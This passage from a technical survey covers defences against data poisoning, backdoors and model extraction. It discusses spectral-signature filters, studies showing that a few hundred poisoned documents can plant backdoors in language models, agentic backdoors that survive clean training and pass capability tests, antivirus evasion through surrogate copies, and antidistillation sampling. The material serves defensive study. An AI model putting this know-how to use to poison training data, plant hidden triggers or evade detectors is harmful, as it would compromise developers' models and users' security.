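Suppose 1,000 files carry the label "harmless" and 50 of them are poisoned. The clean files average 0 in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The poisoned files have the same spread but average 12 in one direction, which puts the average of the whole class at 0.6 there. The variance in that direction is

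1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 12² = 7.84,

compared with 1 in every other direction, so step 3 picks it out. A typical poisoned file scores (12 − 0.6)², or about 130. A clean file three standard deviations below the clean average scores only about 13. Removing the 75 highest scores therefore removes all 50 poisoned files and 25 clean ones.

If only one file in 10,000 is poisoned, the variance in that direction is 1.014, which is too close to 1 to stand out. Tran and colleagues proved that the filter can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

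6σ²/s,

where s is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. At a share of 5%, the averages must be 11 standard deviations apart. At 0.01%, they must be 245 apart. The filter may work at smaller distances, but the proof no longer covers it.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 in one class. In most cases the filter removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but that was too few to keep the backdoor working. The retrained network misclassified 2.0% of images with the trigger, down from 74.2%, while a network trained on clean data misclassified 1.2%.

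Those attacks used visible triggers and wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on poisoned images whose representations lay close to those of clean ones. The filter was run only on the poisoned class, which contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and it could flag 135. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images.

In security data, the "harmless" class contains everything from games to printer drivers, and this variety can hide poisoned samples. The filter still worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, but that is a mild test. A scanner built from decision trees has no neural-network layers for the filter to examine, so its vendor would have to train a separate network for the filtering. This is feasible for programs, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method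 to models that read source code.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

The filter's dependence on the poisoned share matters because attackers may need only a small share. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported this for one kind of backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text to try to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models were trained on more text, as is usual, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team also halved and doubled the amount of text for the two smallest sizes and ran every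 combination three times, for 72 models in all.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

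The study has clear limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Anthropic describes the study's backdoors as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The team did not test models above 13 billion parameters. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, or whether planted documents would reach a real training set.

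Follow-up work in 2026 has addressed some of these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted web comment would end up in training data. They simulated the comments instead of posting them. In a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the usual filters for format, language and quality then passed 5.5% of those pages:

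0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data, which is feasible with automated commenting. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

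Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous behaviour and tested whether it survives later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor remained after this clean training. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

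This backdoor needed much more poison than the gibberish one. With a rare string as the trigger, a model trained on 0.1% poison produced the command on 20.0% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, the rate was 1.4% in a single run. So 250 documents is not a universal threshold, and the number attackers need probably depends on the behaviour they want to implant.

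Studies also disagree about whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a fine-tuned model learned to answer "Michael" in German from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. In another set of runs, 1,500 poisoned examples still had this effect among 400,000 clean ones. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, so adding clean data can strengthen an attack.

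Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that a different attack depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. They fine-tuned models on short, innocuous answers from another model that had been instructed to love a certain country, person or religion, and the new models picked up the preference. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a language model's loss of quality on clean text also grows with the poisoned share, roughly following a power law. Narrow hidden rules seem to depend mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and broad changes mostly on their share, but there are too few studies to be sure.

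The results on narrow rules are a problem for filters that look for an unusual cluster. At a poison share of 0.00016%, the proof for spectral signatures would require the averages of clean and poisoned examples to be more than 1,900 standard deviations apart. A builder who overestimates the share also loses clean data. Preparing for 5% poison means removing 7.5% of the data, nearly all of it clean if the true share is tiny.

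A filter that judges each record separately can work equally well whatever share of the data is poisoned. An attacker who needs to get 250 poisoned documents past it must submit 2,500 if it catches 90% of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. That makes the attack harder, but Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need to catch nearly everything to stop such attacks. Filters also discard clean files by mistake. With 10 million files, 250 of them poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned files and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones discards about 100,000 clean files to remove 225 poisoned ones.

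Some poisoned data is very hard for filters to detect. Draganov and colleagues' attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including spectral signatures, a language model told exactly how the attack worked, and a rewrite of every answer. Most of their datasets were entirely poisoned, so outlier filters had no clean majority to compare against. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz (2026) planted a secret in language models by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training text, which never contained the secret itself.

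These results come from language models, and a malware classifier may take more or fewer poisoned records to compromise. It is safer for a vendor to assume that a small fixed number could be enough. The vendor should therefore ask how many records one outsider could get into the training set, rather than what percentage of the set they would make up.

### Limiting each record's influence

Robust aggregation changes how training combines contributions, so that a few extreme ones cannot dominate. Suppose a vendor lets seven customers' machines each compute an update to the model from local data. For one parameter, the honest machines propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker's machine proposes −15. The ordinary mean is −1.29, which moves the parameter the wrong way. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other five:

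(0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 5 = 0.96.

This is close to the honest average of 1.0. An attacker who knows about the trimming gains nothing by proposing a less extreme value, since proposing 0.8 gives the same result. But if an eighth machine is also an attacker and proposes −15, one of the two values remains after trimming and the result is −1.7. The builder must therefore trim at least as many values from each end as there are attackers.

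A trimmed mean works better against crude sabotage than against backdoors, which can build up through many small, unremarkable updates. Tran and colleagues could not reliably detect backdoor examples using related methods from robust statistics that were designed to stop attacks on overall accuracy.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^λ. Practical versions also allow a small chance that this bound fails. The factor is usually written with ε instead of λ, but here ε is the perturbation budget. The usual method computes a gradient for each record, scales down any gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds random noise to the sum.

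For n poisoned records, the factor becomes e^(nλ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and clean training would produce a model that misses a certain ransomware file in 1% of training runs. With five poisoned records, the chance is at most 1% × e^0.5, or 1.65%. With 50, the factor is 148, which puts the limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To ensure that 250 records could at most double the chance, λ would have to be below 0.003, but values between 1 and 10 are common in practice. The guarantee is therefore useful against only a handful of poisoned records, although the real protection may be better because the guarantee has to hold for even the most harmful records possible.

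Both methods have a drawback that matters particularly in security. The first few samples of a new malware family also look like outliers, and a model that cannot be swayed by a few records will be slow to learn from them.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Partition aggregation gives a much stronger guarantee. Like randomised smoothing it relies on a vote, but the voters are models trained on different data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe it as follows:

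1. Choose a number of parts, k. Compute a number from each record's contents, divide it by k and use the remainder to assign the record to a part. Adding or removing one record then never moves another.
2. Train one model on each part. Sort the records first and fix the random starting values, so that the same data always produces the same model.
3. Run all k models on each new input and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

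An added or removed record affects one part, and so at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the decision therefore withstands

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

added or removed records. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

If 1,000 models vote 640 to 360, moving 140 votes produces a tie at 500 each, so r is 140 if the winner also wins ties and 139 if the runner-up does. An altered record counts twice, because altering it is equivalent to removing one record and adding another, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only 70 altered records, or 69 if the runner-up wins ties.

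According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee requires no assumption about what the poison looks like, so it holds even against poisoned records that no filter could detect.

This defense lowers accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured accuracy on handwritten digits, road signs and CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of added or removed records at which half of all test decisions are still guaranteed to be correct.

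| Images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Records withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

An ordinary network reached 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Tran and colleagues' tests, so splitting the training data into even 50 parts lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. The method suits tasks that a model can learn from few examples. A vendor with millions of files is in a better position than these figures suggest, because splitting the 3.2 million files in EMBER2024 into 1,000 parts would still leave about 3,200 in each. But the scanner would have to run 1,000 models on every file.

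Accuracy is much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images without their labels and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.02% on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels. Each changed label counts only once, so a vote of 640 to 360 withstands 140 of them. A malware-detection vendor can rarely assume that attackers can change only labels, because people who can mislead other scanners can usually also upload files.

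*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each record in several models. Large further gains may not be possible. If an unproved conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both this method and the earlier version are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from data as efficiently as possible.

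A vendor could also divide the data by customer account instead of by file. The same argument would then limit how many hostile accounts the system can tolerate, however many files each one sent. This seems to suit telemetry better, because one attacker can easily supply thousands of files but has to pay for each account.

### Finding and removing a backdoor afterwards

A builder who suspects that a finished model has a backdoor can search for its trigger. For each class, the 2019 method Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that would push inputs from every other class into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the rest, that change is probably a trigger. *BhashaGuard* (2026) points out that the search depends on clean, representative data. The search also assumes that one small trigger works on every input. In 2020 Nguyen and Tran built a backdoor whose trigger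 differs from one input to the next, and Neural Cleanse did not detect it. A malware scanner poses a more basic problem, because its two classes give the method hardly anything to compare.

Pruning removes the parts of a network that a backdoor may be using. The builder runs clean data through the network and deletes units that stay inactive, since only the trigger may activate them. Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg tested pruning in 2018 against an attacker who expected it. The attacker trained the network so that the backdoor used the same units as normal behaviour, and pruning alone failed. Pruning followed by fine-tuning on clean data did much better and in some cases removed the backdoor completely.

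Fine-tuning alone is less reliable at removing backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and the rate depended on how they had planted it. Hu and colleagues designed their poison to survive later training, and their strongest backdoor still worked on 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% of prompts after three successive stages of clean training. That training taught general skills and did not target the backdoor, but a builder who doesn't know the trigger can't easily target it either.

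Published figures can understate how much accuracy a model loses when it is repaired after poisoning. They usually compare the model's accuracy before and after the repair, but poisoning may already have lowered the first figure. *TARE* (2026) therefore compares poisoned CIFAR-10 models with matching models that were never poisoned. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the two were about equally accurate. With 20% poisoned, the poisoned model was 3.58 points less accurate before any repair, so a before-and-after comparison would understate the total loss by that amount.

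A builder can also audit a language model by questioning it directly or having another model do so. Draganov and colleagues found that these audits sometimes revealed their attack when filters had not, but were less effective when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger.

Rollback, which means returning to a model trained before the poison arrived, is the surest remedy if the vendor knows when the poisoning began and has kept the older model. An attacker who expects a rollback can plant the records early and leave the backdoor unused until the vendor has deleted the clean versions. Few published tests cover such attackers, so a vendor has little basis for deciding how long to keep old models. An old detector also misses new malware, as McFadden and colleagues showed in three-year tests. Rollback is therefore best as a stopgap while the vendor retrains on current data without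 the hostile source's files. The vendor needs provenance records to identify those files.

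## Limiting what a classifier's answers reveal

A cloud classifier must answer its customers, so anyone with an account can save the answers and train a copy of the model on them. Output perturbation changes or coarsens the answers so that an attacker learns less from them. It also makes the answers less useful to honest customers, who sometimes lose more than the attacker does.

### How answers train a copy

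Given the target's answers y₁ to yₙ to the inputs x₁ to xₙ, an attacker trains a surrogate f, with parameters θ, to match them:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

An attacker trains the copy in the ordinary way, but with the target's answers in place of an analyst's labels. The inputs need not resemble the target's training data. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) gives the example of copying a classifier of dog breeds by sending it pictures of cats, and cites attacks whose copies reached up to 99% of the target's accuracy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers can also work in rounds, using earlier answers to choose more informative queries.

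Confidence scores teach more than hard labels because they show how far each input is from the decision boundary. Take the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and constant b = 0, and suppose that it converts its total t to a score

p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Anyone can convert a score p back to its total t with t = ln(p/(1 − p)). The inputs (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) get scores of 0.500, 0.881, 0.269 and 0.622, which convert to totals of 0, 2, −1 and 0.5. These are the model's constant and three weights, so anyone who sees the scores can copy the whole model with four queries.

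With hard labels, the same four queries show only which totals are positive. To find the boundary between two inputs, the attacker has to keep halving the gap, and ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Hard labels can't reveal the overall scale, because weights of (4, −2, 1) would give every input the same label as the original weights do. But an attacker needs to know only the boundary to evade the classifier.

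### Rounding the scores

Rounding the scores is the defence that affects honest users least, but it gives little protection. An attacker can still recover weights of 1.99, −0.99 and 0.49 from the example's scores when they are rounded to two decimals. Rounding to one decimal yields 2.20, −0.85 and 0.41, a rough copy that more queries would improve.

Rounding works better against attacks that try to recover a neural network's exact parameters, because those rely on tiny differences between outputs. But *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that gets around rounding by comparing outputs at more widely spaced inputs, and concludes that limiting precision does not generally prevent this kind of extraction. These attacks are a smaller worry for most products because they have two restrictions that surrogate training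 does not. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), they typically need models that calculate with 64-bit numbers, and they work only on fairly small or simple networks.

Rounding also limits customers who set their own thresholds. If a company needs a threshold of 0.97 to keep its false-positive rate at 0.1%, but the service rounds scores to one decimal place, the company has to choose between 0.9 and 1.0.

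### Returning only the top class

*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the top class alone leaks the least of the usual kinds of answer. But customers who get only the top class can't set a threshold, rank alerts by urgency or send uncertain files to a stronger scanner. A provider can instead alter the scores while keeping the top class correct, but an attacker can ignore the scores and train on the top class.

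Attackers can often copy a model even when it returns only hard labels, meaning the class it chose. Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, did this with networks that classify items partly by the links between them, such as researchers linked by joint papers. The attacker could make only 100 queries and saw only hard labels. In a second test, the target also replaced 10% of its answers with wrong ones at random.

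| Data | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, true answers | Copy's accuracy, 10% of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics researchers | 96.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Reddit posts | 94.8% | 82.5% | 79.1% |
| Computer scientists | 93.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| Photographic products | 93.0% | 86.8% | 82.5% |
| Wikipedia articles | 72.5% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

Randomly flipping a tenth of the answers lowered the copies' accuracy by 0.5 to 4.3 points, but it would lower accuracy for honest users by roughly seven to ten. On the physics data, the copy was more accurate than the defended service, which would be right only about 86% of the time. Because random errors follow no pattern, they have little effect on a model trained on many answers, while a customer who asks about one item has to accept the answer given.

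These attackers' unlabelled data came from the same collection as the target's training data, an advantage that some other attackers lack. They used that data to choose 100 representative items to ask about. Malware authors have a similar advantage because they can get large public collections of malware. The copies also needed little training, because the attackers left most of each network at its random starting values and trained only a small final part on the target's answers.

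### Adding random noise

A provider can also add random noise to each score. If the noise is independent each time and has standard deviation σ, an attacker who sends the same query n times and averages the answers reduces the noise to

σ/√n.

If each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, averaging 100 answers to the same query reduces the standard deviation to 0.1/10 = 0.01. At $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, this costs 10 to 15 cents per score.

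Honest users ask about each file only once, so they get the full effect of the noise. Suppose a harmless file has a true score of 0.45 and the customer blocks anything above 0.5. The threshold is only half a standard deviation of the noise above the true score, so the customer would wrongly block the file 31% of the time. Stronger noise would make this error more likely, and the attacker could cancel the added noise by buying more answers.

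Tests of such defences can easily miss this weakness. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that evaluations in language-model research usually send each prompt only once.

### Giving the same query the same answer

The obvious remedy is to make the noise repeatable. The service can store each perturbed answer, or calculate the noise from a secret key and a fingerprint of the input. Either way, 100 identical queries all get the same answer, so averaging the answers doesn't remove the noise.

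An attacker can respond by changing the input slightly each time. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes an attack that averages the answers to several varied copies of one input. Files are easy to vary this way, because changing one unimportant byte produces a new fingerprint and therefore new noise.

Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, propose a defence that handles small variations better. They study systems that predict the cost of each option from details about a user and return only the best option, such as which kinds of video to recommend. They prove that returning a class label is a special case. Their defence has three steps:

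1. Find the truly best option.
2. List it together with any neighbouring options that would become best if the predicted costs changed direction by no more than a small angle r. If there are none, return the best option.
3. Otherwise, pick one option from the list at random, store the choice, and return it whenever the same list comes up again.

Because the service stores a choice for each list and not for each query, a slightly altered query usually gets the same answer. Most users get the best option, since only cases near a boundary change. The average loss to users, measured in predicted costs, is at most

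D × r × C,

where D is the largest distance between any two options and C is the average size of the predicted costs.

In tests with an angle of 0.0015 and up to 3,000 queries, three kinds of copier made larger errors with the defence than without it. Their errors still fell as they made more queries, so the defence slows copying but may not stop it. The proof that copiers must make errors covers only those who assume every answer is truly the best one. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave the study of attackers who account for the defence to future work.

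The method would also do little to protect a malware scanner. With two classes, every file near the threshold has the same list, "malicious" and "harmless", so all those files get the same stored verdict. This moves the threshold slightly, and an attacker who copies the new threshold has copied the rule the product uses.

### Noise aimed at the copier

Random noise points in no particular direction. Prediction poisoning, which Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues published in 2020, chooses the change that would most mislead a surrogate in training. Let y be the true list of class probabilities, y′ the list that the service returns, and g(y) the gradient that a surrogate would compute from y. The service solves

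max over y′ of the angle between g(y′) and g(y), subject to ‖y′ − y‖ ≤ τ,

where the entries of y′ must still be probabilities that add up to 1, and τ limits the change to the answer. The provider can't see the attacker's surrogate, so it calculates the gradients on a stand-in.

Suppose the true answer for three classes is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the surrogate currently gives each class one third. Training pushes the surrogate's output scores in the direction of the difference, (0.27, −0.03, −0.23). If the service instead returns (0.40, 0.21, 0.39), the direction becomes (0.07, −0.12, 0.06). The top class is the same, but the new direction is about 81 degrees from the true one, so the surrogate learns almost nothing useful from this step.

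Altering the returned probabilities to mislead an attacker's surrogate model works poorly with two classes. Raising one probability lowers the other by the same amount, so each answer can push the surrogate only towards the true score or directly away from it. If the true score is 0.95 and the surrogate's current guess is 0.6, the service has to return less than 0.6 to mislead it. If the guess is 0.5, the service has to return less than 0.5, which is the wrong verdict.

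Kariyappa and Qureshi also note that the altered answers remain correlated with the true ones, so they still leak information. They add that the method needs several gradient calculations per query, so each answer takes several orders of magnitude more time and computation.

### Misleading only suspicious queries

Kariyappa and Qureshi's own method, adaptive misinformation, tries to spare honest users by answering them truthfully. It relies on the observation that attackers without good data send unusual inputs, on which a classifier tends to be less confident. The provider trains the main model to be unsure about unrelated images, which makes such inputs easier to spot, and adds a second model that learns to be wrong. The second model's training loss for an example is

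−ln(1 − q),

where q is the probability it gives the correct class. A q of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30 and a q of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11, so training drives it away from the right answer. When the main model's highest probability is above a threshold, the customer gets its answer. As that probability falls below the threshold, the service gradually switches to the second model.

On Flowers-17, a set of pictures of 17 kinds of flower, a copy of a model defended by adaptive misinformation reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for a copy of a model defended by prediction poisoning. Both defended models were themselves about 91% accurate. Across the tests, adaptive misinformation reduced accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5% and needed less than twice the usual computation.

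That is a very good result for image classifiers whose attackers lack suitable pictures, but the defense would be risky in a malware scanner. New malware families appear every month, as Li and colleagues' data showed. Their files could easily look unusual, and the scanner would then deliberately give customers wrong answers about the newest threats. Attackers who send ordinary malware from public collections would probably still get correct answers.

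Attackers can also try to undo the changes by building a recovery function, which estimates the original answer from the perturbed one. *QUEEN* (2024) treats this as the greatest threat to its own defence. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) designed *ModelGuard* to resist such attacks. It limits both the size of the change and how much information the altered answers carry about the originals. If scores of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.97 all become 0.94, for example, no recovery function can tell them apart. It can't hide the classifier's verdict, though, without sometimes giving a wrong one. Tang and colleagues report that *ModelGuard* resisted adaptive attacks significantly better than earlier defences, with less loss of usefulness to customers. It is therefore more worth considering than prediction poisoning if a provider's customers need scores.

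MISLEADER, a 2025 method by Cheng and colleagues, replaces the single model with several models distilled from it. According to *Let Them Steal* (2026), these models answer ordinary queries accurately but respond inconsistently to suspected extraction queries, so the copier trains on contradictory answers. The provider has to run several models, and the defence still works only if copiers' queries differ from customers'. *Let Them Steal* concludes that all these defences trade accuracy for security, which makes them hard to use where customers depend on good answers.

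### What yes-or-no verdicts gave away

The antivirus study by Yang and colleagues is the most relevant test for security products. It tested ten commercial products, including Windows Defender and Kaspersky, and the open-source scanner ClamAV. Each returned only "malicious" or "harmless", the least a scanner can reveal. Those verdicts were enough for the surrogates to reach the 97.43% agreement and 83.78% evasion rate already mentioned.

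Two general-purpose evasion methods that used only the surrogates' verdicts succeeded 9.43% and 20.87% of the time, even though the surrogates agreed closely with the products. Evasion succeeded much more often with surrogates that also predicted which small parts of a file a verdict depended on. Knowing those parts also made it possible to trigger false alarms on harmless programs in nine of the products, with an average success rate of 81.33%. How often a copy agrees with the original is therefore not enough for a vendor to judge how dangerous the copy is.

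The 83.78% is probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. The team tested only static scans, so a product might still have caught some files by their behaviour or through a cloud check. They also concentrated on malware whose detection depended on fewer than 20 bytes, though such malware made up 93.26% of their samples. In a separate check of 48 altered programs, four no longer worked.

The surrogates remained useful despite updates. Over seven months, average agreement with the seven products the team could follow fell from 97.53% to 95.94%, and the evasion rate fell by about seven points. Evasion fell most for Windows Defender, by about 16 points. Yang and colleagues suggest faster updates, random switching between independent sets of detection patterns, and misleading answers to suspected probing. They tested none of these and warn that some could reduce accuracy or efficiency.

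### Whether altered answers also hinder evasion

Coarse or noisy scores make it harder for an attacker who queries a product to tell whether changing a file helps it evade detection. If a change lowers the true score by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker has to average about 800 scores for each version of the file before the difference is twice its standard error. Noise that stays the same each time a file is submitted is a greater obstacle, because resubmitting the file doesn't average it out, and the attacker has to compare groups of slightly different files instead.

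But the attacker can switch to a method that needs only verdicts, or train a surrogate on verdicts and use it to find a change that evades detection. The antivirus results show that using a surrogate can work very well. Altered scores probably make evasion take more time and effort, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent it. None of these studies measured how much output perturbation reduces evasion of a working security product, so a vendor that claims it does should have its own test.

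Altering the verdict would hinder evasion more, but it is dangerous when the product acts on its verdict, because a false "harmless" lets malware run. A vendor could report a misleading verdict and still block the file, but an attacker who can watch whether the file runs will learn the real verdict.

### Limiting and monitoring queries

Query limits leave the answers intact, but copying a model can take fewer queries than honest use. Podhajski and colleagues needed 100 queries on the physics data, while the best earlier method needed about 5,000 for similar accuracy. Rigaki and Garcia needed fewer than 4,000 to copy antivirus products. An attacker who spread 4,000 queries over 20 accounts and 30 days would send fewer than seven a day from each account, while a large company may legitimately scan a million files a day.

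Limits work better against attacks that need a lot of detail. Yang and colleagues used about 67 queries for each malicious file, or nearly seven million per product for the training files alone. They faced no limits because the products ran on the researchers' own computers. A cloud provider would probably have noticed that many queries, which would have cost roughly $7,000 to $10,000 at $1 to $1.50 per thousand.

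A provider can also look for related queries, such as many near-copies of one file from the same account. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that this requires storing past queries and fails against attackers who work together, adapt to the detector or send unrelated inputs. This check is still worth doing because it catches careless attackers and gives the provider a record to investigate.

Proof-of-work defenses make the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. Puzzles of fixed difficulty do little to prevent copying, because at one second per puzzle, 4,000 queries take about 67 minutes. Adam Dziedzic and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 that the difficulty should vary with the query, so that copying takes much more computation than normal use. As with adaptive misinformation, customers with unusual but honest files would be affected, but they would only be delayed,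 which is much better than getting a wrong verdict.

### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark for a classifier is a set of unusual answers to secret inputs, which a surrogate learns when it trains on the original's answers. The provider can later send the secret inputs to a suspected copy. Suppose there are 20 secret inputs, and an unrelated model would give the planted answer to each one 10% of the time. The probability that an unrelated model would give 12 or more of the planted answers is about 1 in 17 million.

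*Neural Honeytrace* presents a watermark designed to plug into existing classifiers. *CREDIT* (2026) measures how much information two models' behaviour shares, and gives theoretical guarantees for the threshold above which one counts as a copy of the other. A malware scanner's vendor should avoid planting answers that label real malware harmless, since anyone who discovered them could use them to evade the scanner.

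Most watermarks only detect theft after it has happened, as Wang, Wu and Huang (2024) note. Their paper, *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking*, proposes a version that also tries to prevent it. Detection is useful against a competitor who sells a copied model, because the provider can buy access and test it. It doesn't help against a malware author, who will keep the copy private.

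## Protecting language models from unauthorised distillation

A provider can make a classifier's scores less precise without changing its decision. This protects a language model less, because a copier trains on the text of its answers. Some services also return a probability for each word, which the provider can round or withhold, but a copier doesn't need these probabilities.

### Why written reasoning is worth copying

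A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In distillation, the original model is called the teacher and the copy the student. The student usually learns by minimising

−Σₜ log p(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁),

where q is the question, r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's response, and p is the probability the student gives to each one. Every token therefore works as a hard label. A response of 2,000 tokens supplies 2,000 of them, while a malware scanner's verdict supplies one. Noise on the probabilities would not change which tokens the student sees, and swapping tokens at random would spoil the text for paying customers.

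Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, but the reasoning contains the steps that lead to it, including false starts and corrections. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic of how much this reasoning adds when training student models. Students trained on the full reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, while those trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

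Most providers of closed models therefore hide the full reasoning and return a summary with the final answer. Google's Gemini originally showed its reasoning, and early research on reasoning models used it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably stopped showing it because it feared distillation.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider that wants to keep showing the reasoning can try to make it bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher picks each token. Normally the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one accordingly. Their method shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student. As in prediction poisoning, the provider uses a stand-in for the unknown student, here a small model called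 the proxy, with parameters θ:

1. Choose a task to protect, such as solving maths problems, and compute the gradient g of the proxy's loss on that task. Moving the parameters a little in the direction g makes the proxy worse at the task.
2. Store two copies of the proxy, a slightly worse one with parameters θ + hg and a slightly better one with θ − hg, where h is a small number.
3. Before each new token, run both copies on the text so far. For every candidate token v, compute Δ(v) = [log p(v; θ + hg) − log p(v; θ − hg)] / 2h.
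4. Draw the next token with probability proportional to p_T(v) × e^(γΔ(v)), where p_T(v) is the teacher's own probability and γ sets the strength of the defence.
5. Add the token to the text and return to step 3.

The provider needs to know how much the proxy's loss would rise if the proxy trained on v. A small training step on v moves the parameters along the gradient of log p(v; θ), so the loss changes in proportion to

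⟨g, ∇log p(v; θ)⟩,

the inner product of the two gradients. Computing this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But the same product is also the rate at which log p(v; θ) rises as the parameters move along g. The two stored copies are enough to estimate that rate for all tokens at once, so the defence costs two extra runs of a small model per token.

Suppose the teacher is partway through a calculation and is choosing among four words:

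| Next word | Teacher's probability | Δ | Chance at γ = 0.5 | Chance at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add" | 50% | −1 | 32.5% | 0.5% |
| "then" | 30% | 0 | 32.1% | 5.8% |
| "perhaps" | 19.99% | 1 | 35.3% | 78.0% |
| "banana" | 0.01% | 3 | 0.05% | 15.7% |

At the lower strength, the most instructive word is no longer the most likely, but the text still makes sense. At the higher strength, nonsense appears almost one time in six.

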